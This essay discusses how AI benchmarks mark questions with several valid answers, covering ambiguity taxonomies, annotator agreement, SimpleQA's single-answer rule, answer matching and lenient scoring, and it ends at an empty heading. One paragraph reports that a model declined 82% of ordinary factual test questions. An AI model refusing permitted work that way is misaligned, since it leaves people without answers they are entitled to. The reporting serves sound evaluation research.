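# Marking Answers to Questions with No Single Correct Answer in AI Evaluation

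## Why some questions have no single correct answer

Researchers and companies test AI systems by asking them a fixed set of questions, usually marking each reply right or wrong and reporting the percentage right. This works for "What is the capital of France?" but less well for much of what people ask chatbots. Asked "What is the best laptop for a student?", one system may recommend a light, cheap machine and another a heavier, faster one, each with sensible reasons. A marker with a single stored answer has to mark at least one of them wrong. A better stored answer would not help much, because the right laptop depends on the student's budget, whether the course is history or film editing, what shops stock this year, and partly what the student likes.

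Many of the questions people ask chatbots call for judgment. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries from real chatbot conversations as either factoid, meaning a single verifiable source can settle them, or analytical, meaning they need comparison, prediction, instruction or advice. About 60% were analytical. One of the paper's examples, "Which country provides the best financial aid?", has the same form as the laptop question. The figure is only a rough guide to how many questions lack a single answer, because the analytical examples include an estimate of purchasing power lost to inflation, which has more or less one answer, and the factoid examples include "Foods high in protein", which has dozens.

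### From answers to an accuracy figure

Before a test can run, someone has to store a reference answer (many papers say "gold answer") with each question. Together, the reference answers form the answer key. The system answers every question, and a person or program compares each answer with the key, which is the difficult step. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so 70 correct out of 100 gives 70%.

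The simplest comparison is exact match, in which a program checks whether the system's answer and the reference answer are the same string, usually after light cleaning. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) scored answers this way, and even its human test-takers seemed to do rather badly, partly because "July 5, 1945" does not match "5 July 1945" and "The Patriots" does not match "New England Patriots". A partial remedy is to store several strings for one answer. For example, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) accepted both "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan".

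Annotators, the people who label questions or mark answers, have no difficulty with such cases, but they are slow and expensive. Many evaluations now instead use a judge, a language model that marks the answers of other systems. Judges also assess meaning, but *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are expensive at scale, sensitive to the wording of the instructions, and known to favour longer answers and answers in a certain position.

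Reading for meaning deals with differences in wording but does not by itself solve the laptop problem, as the same paper shows. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes and rank three of them equally at the top: exact answers, equivalent answers in other words, and "alternative-correct" answers, which differ from the reference but are still right. Their example is "Name three cities in Europe", where two perfect answers may have no city in common. They also propose an automatic score, which turns the reference answer and the system's answer into full statements and uses a classifier to estimate whether each statement entails the other, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Entailment has a weight of 1, neutrality 0.30 and contradiction 0, and the two directions count for 0.85 and 0.15 of the total. Two correct lists of different cities do not entail each other, so if the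 classifier is certain that they are neutral, the score is 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.30. An answer that entails the reference and follows from it, again with certainty, gets 1, although the paper's own classes rank the two answers equally. Any method that only measures distance from a stored answer has this problem, however well it handles language.

### How several answers can all be valid

Some differences between answers are superficial. The clearest example is the same answer worded differently, as with the dates and team names above. Differences in level of detail are nearly as superficial. Asked "Where is the Colosseum?", one system may write "Rome", another "Italy" and a third "Europe". A marker may find "Rome" more useful, but all three answers are true.

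A question is ambiguous if it has several readings whose answers conflict. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the asker means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state. The second reading can be hard to see. Min and colleagues cite a search about how many career sacks the American football player Clay Matthews has. The answer is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III, but someone who knows of only one of them will not notice the ambiguity.

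The correct answer to a question can depend on when and where someone asks it, even when the meaning of the words doesn't change. Zhang and Choi give the example "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", for which the answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. They also ask which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorized first, which was AstraZeneca in South Korea and Pfizer in the United States. They estimate that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, depend on time or place in this way. Graders who use an answer key that nobody updates will eventually mark correct answers wrong.

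Some questions ask for members of a set. "Where was Pirates of the Caribbean 2 filmed?" has several correct answers, and if the answer key lists only some of them, a system that names another looks wrong. A diligent person could complete that key, but nobody could list all the sensible answers to an open question such as "How should I organize my desk?" An open question has one reading and several compatible valid answers.

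Finally, some questions have no single correct answer because the answer depends on taste or values. *SubjQA* (Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues, 2020) defines subjectivity in terms of private states, such as opinions and beliefs, which nobody else can observe or verify. Bjerva and colleagues asked crowdworkers to score questions about products and services from 1 to 5 according to whether the question sought an opinion ("How good is this book?") or a fact ("is this a hard-cover?"). They also cite earlier work by McAuley and Yang in which workers labelled around 20% of product queries subjective.

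It is normal for a question, like the laptop one, to fall under several of these headings. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models, and allowed more than one label per query. "What is the best team in the league?", for example, is both incomplete, because it names no league, and subjective. GPT-4o labelled 76% of the queries open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and just under 2% ambiguous. "Open-ended" is a broad category that covers any request allowing several detailed responses, including "explain how" questions with well-established answers.

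### Real searches, and two ways to call them ambiguous

The best-known count of ambiguous questions is much higher than the figure of under 2%. In 2020 Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions from NQ-Open and paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each. When workers found more than one, they also made minimal edits to the question to produce versions that each had a single answer. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became a question about the London premiere (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November 2001). Workers found several answers for 51% of the questions in the development set and 56% in the test set. The share in the training set was 47%, probably because only one worker looked at each question there.

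So the amount of ambiguity people find depends on how hard they look. This may well explain some of the gap with Malaviya and colleagues, who used a model to label queries instead of having workers research each one, though the queries also differ in kind. Two workers who searched independently often found different sets of answers. Their overlap was 60.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra answers. After another worker checked and merged the lists, agreement with the researchers' own answers was 89.0 on a sample of 50 questions.

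The "over half" figure should also be treated with care because Min and colleagues counted any question with several distinct, equally plausible answers as ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses variety with conflict. They call a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers cannot both hold under a single interpretation of the question. A question with many compatible answers is therefore unambiguous. They used this definition to build QUIREQA, a collection of 4,703 questions, each in exactly one of four classes.

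| Class in QUIREQA | Example | Valid answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-detectable ambiguous | "who sings this" | Depend on what "this" is | 1,512 |
| Knowledge-dependent ambiguous | "What does Billy Preston play?" | Basketball (the athlete); piano (the musician) | 737 |
| Closed unambiguous | "Where is the Colosseum?" | Rome; Italy | 1,458 |
| Open unambiguous | "How can I sleep well at night?" | Keep regular hours; avoid caffeine before bed; and so on | 996 |

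The 996 open questions make up 21% of the collection, but this is not an estimate of how often people ask them. Lee and colleagues took 948 of them from a single set of human-written instructions, which they had filtered for general questions and brainstorming. They stored a finite set of valid answers for each closed question but only one representative answer for each open question, because they could not list all the others. Scoring a system strictly against that one answer would test whether it happened to give the same answer.

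To build the collection, they also drew 2,000 of the questions that Min and colleagues had annotated. They dropped 321 whose answers change over time and checked the remaining 1,679 by hand, using a practical version of the definition: two answers belong to one interpretation if a single response can contain both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. They relabeled 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous. Some of these questions had answers that were parts of one list, like the filming locations. Others had answers that named the same thing at different levels of detail, such as the peak, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine stands. In others, the answers described aspects of one fact, such as the band and its vocalist for "Who sings A Crazy Little Thing Called Love?" They relabeled only 15 questions from unambiguous to ambiguous, because the original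 annotators had missed a competing interpretation.

After these changes, 414 of the 1,679 questions counted as ambiguous, which implies that about 605 had that label before and a third of them lost it. If the same proportion applied to all of Min and colleagues' data, the share of ambiguous questions would fall from "over half" to somewhat more than a third. This projection is rough because Lee and colleagues chose their sample with class balance in mind. Still, it suggests that much of the variety in real search questions is harmless and that a good deal of true ambiguity remains.

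The practical test is less precise than it seems. QUIREQA counts "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous because the answer is 1987 for the animated short and 1989 for the prime-time show. But one sentence can give both dates without misleading anyone if it says which date goes with which. The same is true of Tbilisi and Atlanta. The test separates the classes only if annotators compare the answers without the explanations that would reconcile them, and annotators have to judge how much explanation is already part of an answer.

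### Measuring agreement on such judgments

Researchers check judgments of this sort by having two people label the same items independently. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each label, then

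κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 questions into "one valid answer" and "several valid answers". Both choose "several" for 20 questions and "one" for 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each annotator choosing "several" for ten of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each annotator used "several" for 30% of the questions and "one" for 70%, so by chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58 of the questions. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

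The correction for chance has the largest effect when one label is rare. If the two annotators both marked 80 of 100 questions as "one" and each marked a different ten as "several", they would agree on 80% of the questions without ever marking the same question "several". Chance agreement would be 82%, so kappa would be about −0.11.

For QUIREQA, two of the researchers labelled the same 150 questions under conditions that favoured agreement, reaching 88% agreement and a high kappa of 0.81. They had helped devise the classes they were applying, and 50 of the questions were of the surface-detectable kind, which includes strings such as "iuuui".

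### Whether "best" answers are compatible

The questions about desks and sleep fit QUIREQA's open class well because their answers are compatible. One can keep regular hours and also avoid caffeine, for example. The laptop question is harder to classify because its answers compete. If "the best laptop for a student is A" is true, then "the best laptop for a student is B" seems to be false, which makes the question ambiguous under the definition. But if it is read as a request for advice, it belongs with the open questions. Lee and colleagues also left out questions whose answer depends on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", so one could argue that the laptop question doesn't belong in the collection.

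Separating a question's hidden readings is only a partial defense of the definition. "Best for a history student with little money" and "best for a film student" are different questions, and each could have its own answer. This explains some of the disagreement between recommendations, probably a lot of it. But two well-informed people who have the same student and budget in mind may still disagree, because one cares more about the keyboard and the other about the screen.

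Philosophers of language call such cases faultless disagreement. In an example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty and Margaret says that they are not. They seem to disagree, and neither seems to have made an error. Contextualists hold, roughly, that "tasty" means tasty by the speaker's standards, so the two statements are compatible. Relativists hold that Margaret denies exactly what Bob asserts, but that its truth varies with the standard of taste one applies. Realists think that one of them is wrong. Philosophers have used the example to argue for and against all three positions. An instruction to annotators that depends on whether two "best" answers can both be true therefore assumes an answer to a question philosophers have not settled.

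People who write such instructions have drawn the line in different places. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked expert annotators to classify disagreements among the web pages returned by searches for 458 queries. Their test was whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers. By that test, subjective questions such as "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" have incompatible answers, while answers based on different readings of a question are compatible. For example, "CI" in a police context can mean confidential informant or circle inspector, and a sensible person accepts both. Lee and colleagues would presumably call the "CI" question ambiguous, as they do the capital of Georgia. The two groups use nearly the same word for their criterion but reach opposite results, because Cattan and colleagues compare answers across readings and Lee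 and colleagues compare them within one reading. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a later version of the categories, which separates subjective and contentious questions from underspecified ones whose answers do not contradict each other. Malaviya and colleagues do not consider compatibility and classify questions with "best" or "worst" as "subjective", meaning that the answer depends on opinions or personal values.

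This last course seems more workable for marking. Lee and colleagues designed their definition for deciding whether a system should ask the user what they meant before it answers, and conflict between readings is the right thing to look for in that case. A marker, by contrast, has to decide whether to accept a given answer. They can accept laptop A from one system and laptop B from another without settling whether both could be best, just as a teacher can give full marks to two essays with opposite conclusions. They can still reject a laptop that costs three times what most students can pay, or one that went out of production years ago, because it is a poor answer by almost anyone's standards. A multiple-valid-answers label marks a question as having more than one acceptable answer but doesn't specify which answers are acceptable.

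## The case for scoring only questions with one answer

The simplest way to spare markers from deciding which answers are acceptable is to leave out questions with several valid answers, or rewrite them so that only one answer is valid. The best argument for doing so is that it makes scores easier to interpret. If every question has one answer that anyone can look up, an accuracy of 70% means that the system knew, or at least produced, 70% of the answers. If some questions have several valid answers and the key holds only one, a system can be marked wrong even when it knows the answer in the key. For example, a system that names one filming location when the key lists another may well know both. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only facts with one answer in *MAPLE*, a test of ways to draw more stored knowledge out of language models. They argue that the test would otherwise confuse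 a lack of knowledge with a preference for another valid answer.

Even when the key lists every valid answer, questions with more valid answers can be easier to get right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, built 12,000 factual questions from templates such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two given years. By changing details such as the range of years, they produced questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, all of them in the key. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, got 48.0% of the one-answer questions right, and 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.7% of those with two, four and six answers. Newer models will score differently, but any model that knows only some of the names should do better when more names count as correct. A model's score on a test that mixes these questions therefore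 depends partly on the proportion of each kind.

Some other measurements also depend on a question having one answer. Researchers often estimate a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives that answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol replies "acetaminophen" 18 times out of 20, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, the model is again right 18 times out of 20, but it names acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Its estimated confidence in acetaminophen is therefore only 0.3, which makes it look as if the model were mostly guessing.

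Penalties for wrong answers raise a similar problem. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions by the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although it answered 36% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 39%. GPT-5 scored lower because it guessed wrongly far more often when it did not know. Under this rule, a system that gave a valid answer missing from the key would lose a point as well as fail to gain one.

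### Writing questions that have one answer

The best-known test to adopt the rule is OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) required each question to have a "single, indisputable answer". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that this makes answers easy to grade. Many ordinary questions do not qualify until someone narrows them. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They had to write "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season.

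A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and also judged whether the question had only one correct answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the second person saw no problem. As a final check, a third person answered a random 1,000 of the surviving questions, and an automatic grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues reviewed these by hand and found that the grader had been wrong about 15, the third person had been careless with 13, and the other 28 were due to faults in the questions. Some of those questions still had more than one correct answer. For instance, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

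Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that only about 3% of the questions are faulty. The true share may be somewhat higher, because this check only catches a fault when the third person's answer differs from the key. If all three people think of the same Clay Matthews, none of them will notice that the question could also refer to the other one.

Later tests rewrite questions automatically. The question generator for *AA-Omniscience* changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" It removed a question about a copper mine's output because no revision made it clear enough. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) used a language model to turn "Who is the CEO?" into a question about a named company in 2015. Such rewriting keeps the topic but can change the skill being tested. A law student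 could answer the original contract law question with any of several leading cases, while the new version tests recall of one particular judgment.

The same treatment would ruin the laptop question. Which laptop a certain magazine ranked first in its 2026 student guide is a question with a single, checkable answer, but it would test memory of the magazine. A system could get it right while giving students terrible advice.

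### Removing questions from a finished test

In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. Much of the cut was unrelated to multiple answers. The original contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then checked these for conflicts between sources. They removed questions with non-numeric answers if they were clearly ambiguous or their sources pointed to different answers, and corrected stored answers where they could. They also removed numeric questions whose sources did not agree with the stored answer to within 5%.

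| Step | Questions left | Score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After checking non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After checking numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After keeping the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its accuracy. On that basis, it had about 658 correct answers before the check and 627 after the first step. If no stored answers had changed, it would have been right on about 31 of the 101 questions removed in that step, well below its average. Removing the next 44 questions lowered its count by about 20, so they were much closer to the rest in difficulty.

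The rise of 2.5 points over the two steps shows that questions with conflicting sources, faulty stored answers, or both were holding the score down. Haas and colleagues do not separate the two effects. The rise does not show that Gemini's rejected answers were valid. Questions with conflicting sources may simply be obscure, and when two websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve, one of them is presumably wrong. The rise certainly does not show that the model's factual recall improved.

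The next step in the table fits less well with the view that such questions should be removed. Haas and colleagues kept the same questions but accepted a range of numbers as correct. For example, the stored answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and they now accepted anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Accepting ranges raised the score by 1.9 points, nearly as much as removing 145 questions had. They then kept only the hardest 1,000 questions to leave room for progress, which brought the score back down almost to the 55.1 that Gemini had on the original SimpleQA.

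*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of such faults in exam questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and 14 experts re-examined 100 questions from each subject to create MMLU-Redux. They checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, how many options were correct and whether the answer key was right. They gave each faulty question one label. Weighting the results by subject size gives an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty: 2.47% are unclear, 1.54% have multiple correct answers, 1.42% have the wrong key, 0.62% have no correct answer and 0.44% have unclear options.

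The 1.54% figure is little help in judging how common questions like the laptop one are. It counts only questions for which the test offers two acceptable options, sometimes because one option is a synonym of another. A question with several answers because its wording is ambiguous would probably fail the earlier check for clarity and so not be counted. Professional law, the largest subject, accounts for more than three quarters of the estimate. Eleven of its 100 sampled questions had multiple correct answers, and Gema and colleagues note that the subject assumes US law without clearly distinguishing between jurisdictions. A different sample of 100 could easily have contained anywhere from six to seventeen such questions.

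Removing the faulty questions changed some rankings of 2024 models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first, though it had been only three points behind the leader before the removal. Of the 57 faulty virology questions, 33 had the wrong answer marked as correct and only four had multiple correct answers. These results therefore support correcting answer keys more strongly than removing questions with several correct answers.

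A recent audit of physics tests reports much larger changes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to look for wrong keys, bad grading and badly posed questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% as the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. However, the physicists had examined only questions that the same model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. If the model had scored zero on the 86 dropped questions, removing them alone would have raised its score to about 82%.

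The results for CMT-Benchmark, a test of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, are more convincing. Physicists repaired 29 questions, dropped one and kept the same grader, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs corrected the reference answers, so we cannot credit the whole rise to clearer questions. Still, the repairs show that experts can often supply a missing assumption instead of discarding the question.

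### Comparing free-form answers with one reference

Multiple-choice tests also give each question one stored answer, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that these tests measure the wrong skill. They trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They propose a method called answer matching, in which the system sees only the question and answers in its own words, and a second language model decides whether that answer means the same as the reference.

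Answer matching works only if the question is specific enough without its options. "Which of the following is a mammal?" is a good multiple-choice question but is unsuitable for answer matching, because "whale" and "badger" are both right. Chandak and colleagues had two annotators check each question, and reported results only on questions that both agreed were specific and had a unique answer, not counting paraphrases. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

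Matching answers to a reference works very well on such questions. When DeepSeek V3 did this for a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify, its agreement with the program was 0.98 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. Its agreement was only 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference. On the other two sets, over 80% of the errors strong judges made without a reference were cases where they accepted answers that human graders had rejected.

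This is good evidence for keeping a reference answer and against letting judges accept whatever seems valid. It is less decisive for the science and general knowledge questions than for the mathematics, because the human graders for those questions also marked against the reference. If a reference was wrong or incomplete, a judge accepting a true answer would appear to have made an error.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their filter removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions, where unique answers are more common. They say that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers, and recommend either making questions more specific or providing a list of valid answers.

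### What such tests leave out

The main objection is that these tests ignore much of what people ask. Most of the queries Ceron and colleagues examined were analytical, and most of those could not meet OpenAI's rule as they stand. A SimpleQA score would then be weak evidence of whether a system recommends good laptops.

Defenders of SimpleQA can point out that Wei and colleagues describe its narrow scope as a main limitation and call it an open question whether accuracy on short factual answers predicts accuracy on long ones. That is a fair answer to the charge that SimpleQA is a bad test, since a test is not faulty for leaving out what it was not designed to measure. Factual knowledge also matters for advice, because a system that is wrong about prices and battery life may recommend the wrong laptop. But someone who uses the score to choose a chatbot for advice is assuming that accuracy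 on short factual questions predicts good advice, which SimpleQA does not test.

Even "factual knowledge" slightly overstates what these tests measure. About a third of the answers in SimpleQA are dates and another quarter are people's names, at least partly because such answers are easy to make unique. Having a single correct answer for each question also does not by itself give accuracy a clear meaning. The research organisation Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that when it gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracy reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their "single best guess", and the average refusal rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

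The strongest form of the argument also conflates having one answer with having answers that can be checked. Chandak and colleagues mention tasks that ask for a graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property, such as containing a cycle. These tasks have infinitely many correct answers, and checking the property directly is easier than comparing the graph with a stored one. Removing such a question because it has more than one answer would not make the test more reliable.

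### Tests from 2026 that keep or relax the rule

Most of the tests from 2026 discussed here keep the rule in some form. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new language model, still includes SimpleQA Verified. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) asked contributors for questions with a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer", such as a number or a polynomial, and ruled out proofs. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) filters exam questions much as answer matching does, using a language model to discard those that are unclear without their options. The forecasting test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) requires a well-defined answer for its yes/no questions. The test also has free-response questions, but the paper describes validating their answers as "inherently ambiguous" because several solutions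 are valid.

Questions with one answer can be hard to identify. *IRB* (2026), a method for generating factual questions, uses a language model to sort questions into single-answer and multiple-answer groups. According to its instructions, the word "the" does not guarantee a single answer, since many films could fit a question about "the film" that premiered at Cannes. The instructions also list superlatives such as "the oldest" as a sign of a single answer. This rule is sensible for factual questions, but applied literally it would put "the best laptop for a student" in the single-answer group.

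Other researchers have dropped the single-answer rule but still mark answers against a key. The test by Wang and colleagues does this, as does *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which gives its judge separate instructions for single-answer, multi-answer and ambiguous questions. An answer to a multi-answer question may leave out some correct items, but every item it names must be on the list. A human annotator who marked a sample of the answers agreed with the judge on 98.0% of the single-answer questions, 99.3% of the multi-answer ones and all of the ambiguous ones. So marking need not be less reliable when a question has several valid answers, provided someone can list them. Wang and colleagues left out requests such as "Tell me a great scientist in 2025" because nobody could complete the list, and they would have left out the laptop question for the same reason.

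## The case for accepting any valid answer

Nobody can list every good laptop for a student, but a marker can check a single recommendation without such a list. People who would accept any valid answer start from this point. Whoever writes an answer key records an answer they find acceptable. Unless they also searched for all the others, a valid answer may be missing only because they did not think of it or write it down. If a marker calls such an answer wrong, the accuracy figure partly measures how often the system happens to choose the same answer as the key's writer.

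A large share of a model's answers can be valid but unlike the reference. Yotkova and colleagues had people sort about 1,000 answers from each of three older models into eight classes. The "alternative-correct" class, for these valid answers, received 235 from GPT-4o, 242 from Qwen3-8B and 102 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their automatic score did badly on this class, giving Gemini's valid alternatives an average of 0.27, compared with 0.39 for its plainly wrong answers.

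These shares may differ for questions that people ask chatbots, because Yotkova and colleagues took their questions from multiple-choice tests and removed the options. A question written for four options often has many more right answers without them. Only one person labelled each answer, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

### The laptop question with a budget of $600

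A stated budget makes the laptop question easier to mark. Suppose a test asks for the best laptop for a student with $600 to spend, and the only reference answer is model A, which costs $550. The table shows five invented answers and three ways to mark them. Under strict scoring, only an answer that matches the reference counts as correct. Under automatic credit, every answer counts as correct once the question is labeled as having multiple valid answers. Under lenient scoring, an answer counts as correct if a marker has checked it and found it valid, even if it doesn't match the reference.

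| Answer | Strict scoring | Automatic credit | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, $550, described accurately | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Model B, $590, described accurately | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| A model that no company makes | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Model C, which costs $1,500 | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Model D, $580, with twice its real memory | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

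In this example, strict scoring results in one wrong mark, on model B. Automatic credit results in three, because nobody reads the system's answers. Lenient scoring results in none, but only because someone looked up the models, prices and specifications.

Whether strict scoring or automatic credit makes fewer mistakes depends on the mix of answers. If 95 of 100 answers recommended real, affordable laptops other than model A and the other five were bad, strict scoring would make 95 mistakes and automatic credit only five. Strict scoring therefore gets worse on such questions as systems get better. Automatic credit would make few mistakes in that case, but it would not show which systems had invented a laptop.

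Checking whether a laptop exists is usually easy, but checking its price requires rules about which country, shops and day count, and whether to include tax. A test's designers can set those rules in advance. A $300 laptop whose battery lasts two hours is harder to mark, because it passes every factual check but is still poor advice for most students. The marker has to use judgment, and two markers may disagree.

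Supporters of lenient scoring can reply that markers may disagree about some borderline laptops, but that this is a smaller problem than rejecting every laptop except one, as strict scoring does. The reply seems right in this example because the budget rules out so many laptops. Without a budget, even the $1,500 laptop would be debatable.

Model D's answer raises a different difficulty because it recommends an affordable laptop but describes it falsely. In the scheme of Yotkova and colleagues, a correct answer with a false addition is "overinclusive-invalid", which ranks below an incomplete answer and above a simply wrong one. A more lenient judge prompt, used in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how systems that look up documents handle longer conversations, allows extra details that do not change or contradict the answer. Under this rule, a judge might pass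 model D by counting only the laptop's name as the answer. That would be reasonable for a factual question with a short answer. But in a recommendation, the memory is part of the reason to buy the laptop, so a marker has to treat the description as part of the answer.

### Designing the label

Model B can only get its mark if the test has some way to record that answers outside the key may be valid. Test designers have done this in different ways, sometimes under the same name. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of UK public health guidance, screened its multiple-choice questions for faults including "Multiple Correct Answers", where the stored answer is true but other options are equally valid. Gema and colleagues also treated multiple correct answers as a fault. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of AI agents that use websites, "Multiple Correct Answers" is instead a feature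 that lets a task have a list of acceptable reference answers. The judge compares the agent's answer with each of them separately, and one match is enough.

So the same phrase can mark a question for removal or describe a way to keep it. Neither use would help model B, because *TimeWarp* only accepts answers that match one on the list.

Evaluators can label either questions or answers. Lee and colleagues labelled questions, deciding whether each belonged in their open class from its valid answers, without looking at any tested system. "Alternative-correct" is a label for answers. Labelling questions takes less work, because someone does it once for each question, however many systems take the test. Labelling answers distinguishes model B from the laptop that no company makes, which labelling questions does not, but it requires a new judgment for each distinct answer that does not match the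 key. With 20 systems and 1,000 questions, that could mean thousands of judgments.

Labelling questions can also be hard. When two experts reviewed 150 generated questions for *Healthy LLMs?*, they agreed on 81% of them, with a kappa of only 0.39. The paper reports that even experts found it hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question could have.

Another choice is whether to assign the label before or after seeing the systems' answers. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, assigned it before. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw each question, the options and the key, but none of the tested models' answers. It chose its own answer and then gave the key one of five ratings: correct, wrong, outdated, unclear or faulty, or correct although another option was just as easy to defend. It examined 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107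 that all twelve tested models missed, and 60 that all twelve got right. The researchers shuffled these together so the auditor could not tell which group a question came from.

This procedure keeps the auditor from calling an answer defensible just because many models gave it. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models gave the same answer. The audit upheld a complaint about the key for 59 of these, and in 45 cases the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer. This is fairly good evidence that many of the keys were wrong or incomplete. A doctor's agreement would be stronger evidence, because a language model may have learned the same mistakes as the models it is checking. Some of the 59 complaints were about wrong or outdated keys, so they can't be used to count the questions with several valid answers.

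In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers corrected the answer keys of three reading tests partly by looking at what language models had already answered. If a model gave a valid answer that the key lacked, they added it, so "Salma Hayek" counted as well as "Salma Hayek Pinault". They also tried to think of other valid answers themselves.

Looking at the answers can reveal a possibility that nobody had thought of. Someone who knows of only one Clay Matthews may discover the other when a system gives that player's number of sacks. But the longer key favours the models that helped to extend it, and a later system that gives another valid answer is in the same position as model B. Evaluators can correct this by checking new answers whenever a new system takes the test and marking the earlier systems again if the key grows.

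Even these researchers marked a question as bad if it was so open that too many answers might be valid. Their method helps with actors' names, but it would exclude the question about organizing a desk and probably the one about laptops.

The most important choice is whether a marker still checks each answer to a labelled question. A marker can treat the label as a reason to skip the check, as in automatic credit, or as a reason to consider answers beyond the key. The table above supports the second approach. However, simply telling a judge to accept any valid answer is also risky, because judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many answers, as Chandak and colleagues found. A safer design would give the judge the reference answer as one example of a good answer, the conditions that any other answer must meet, and a way to look up current prices and specifications.

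### The EfficientQA competition of 2020

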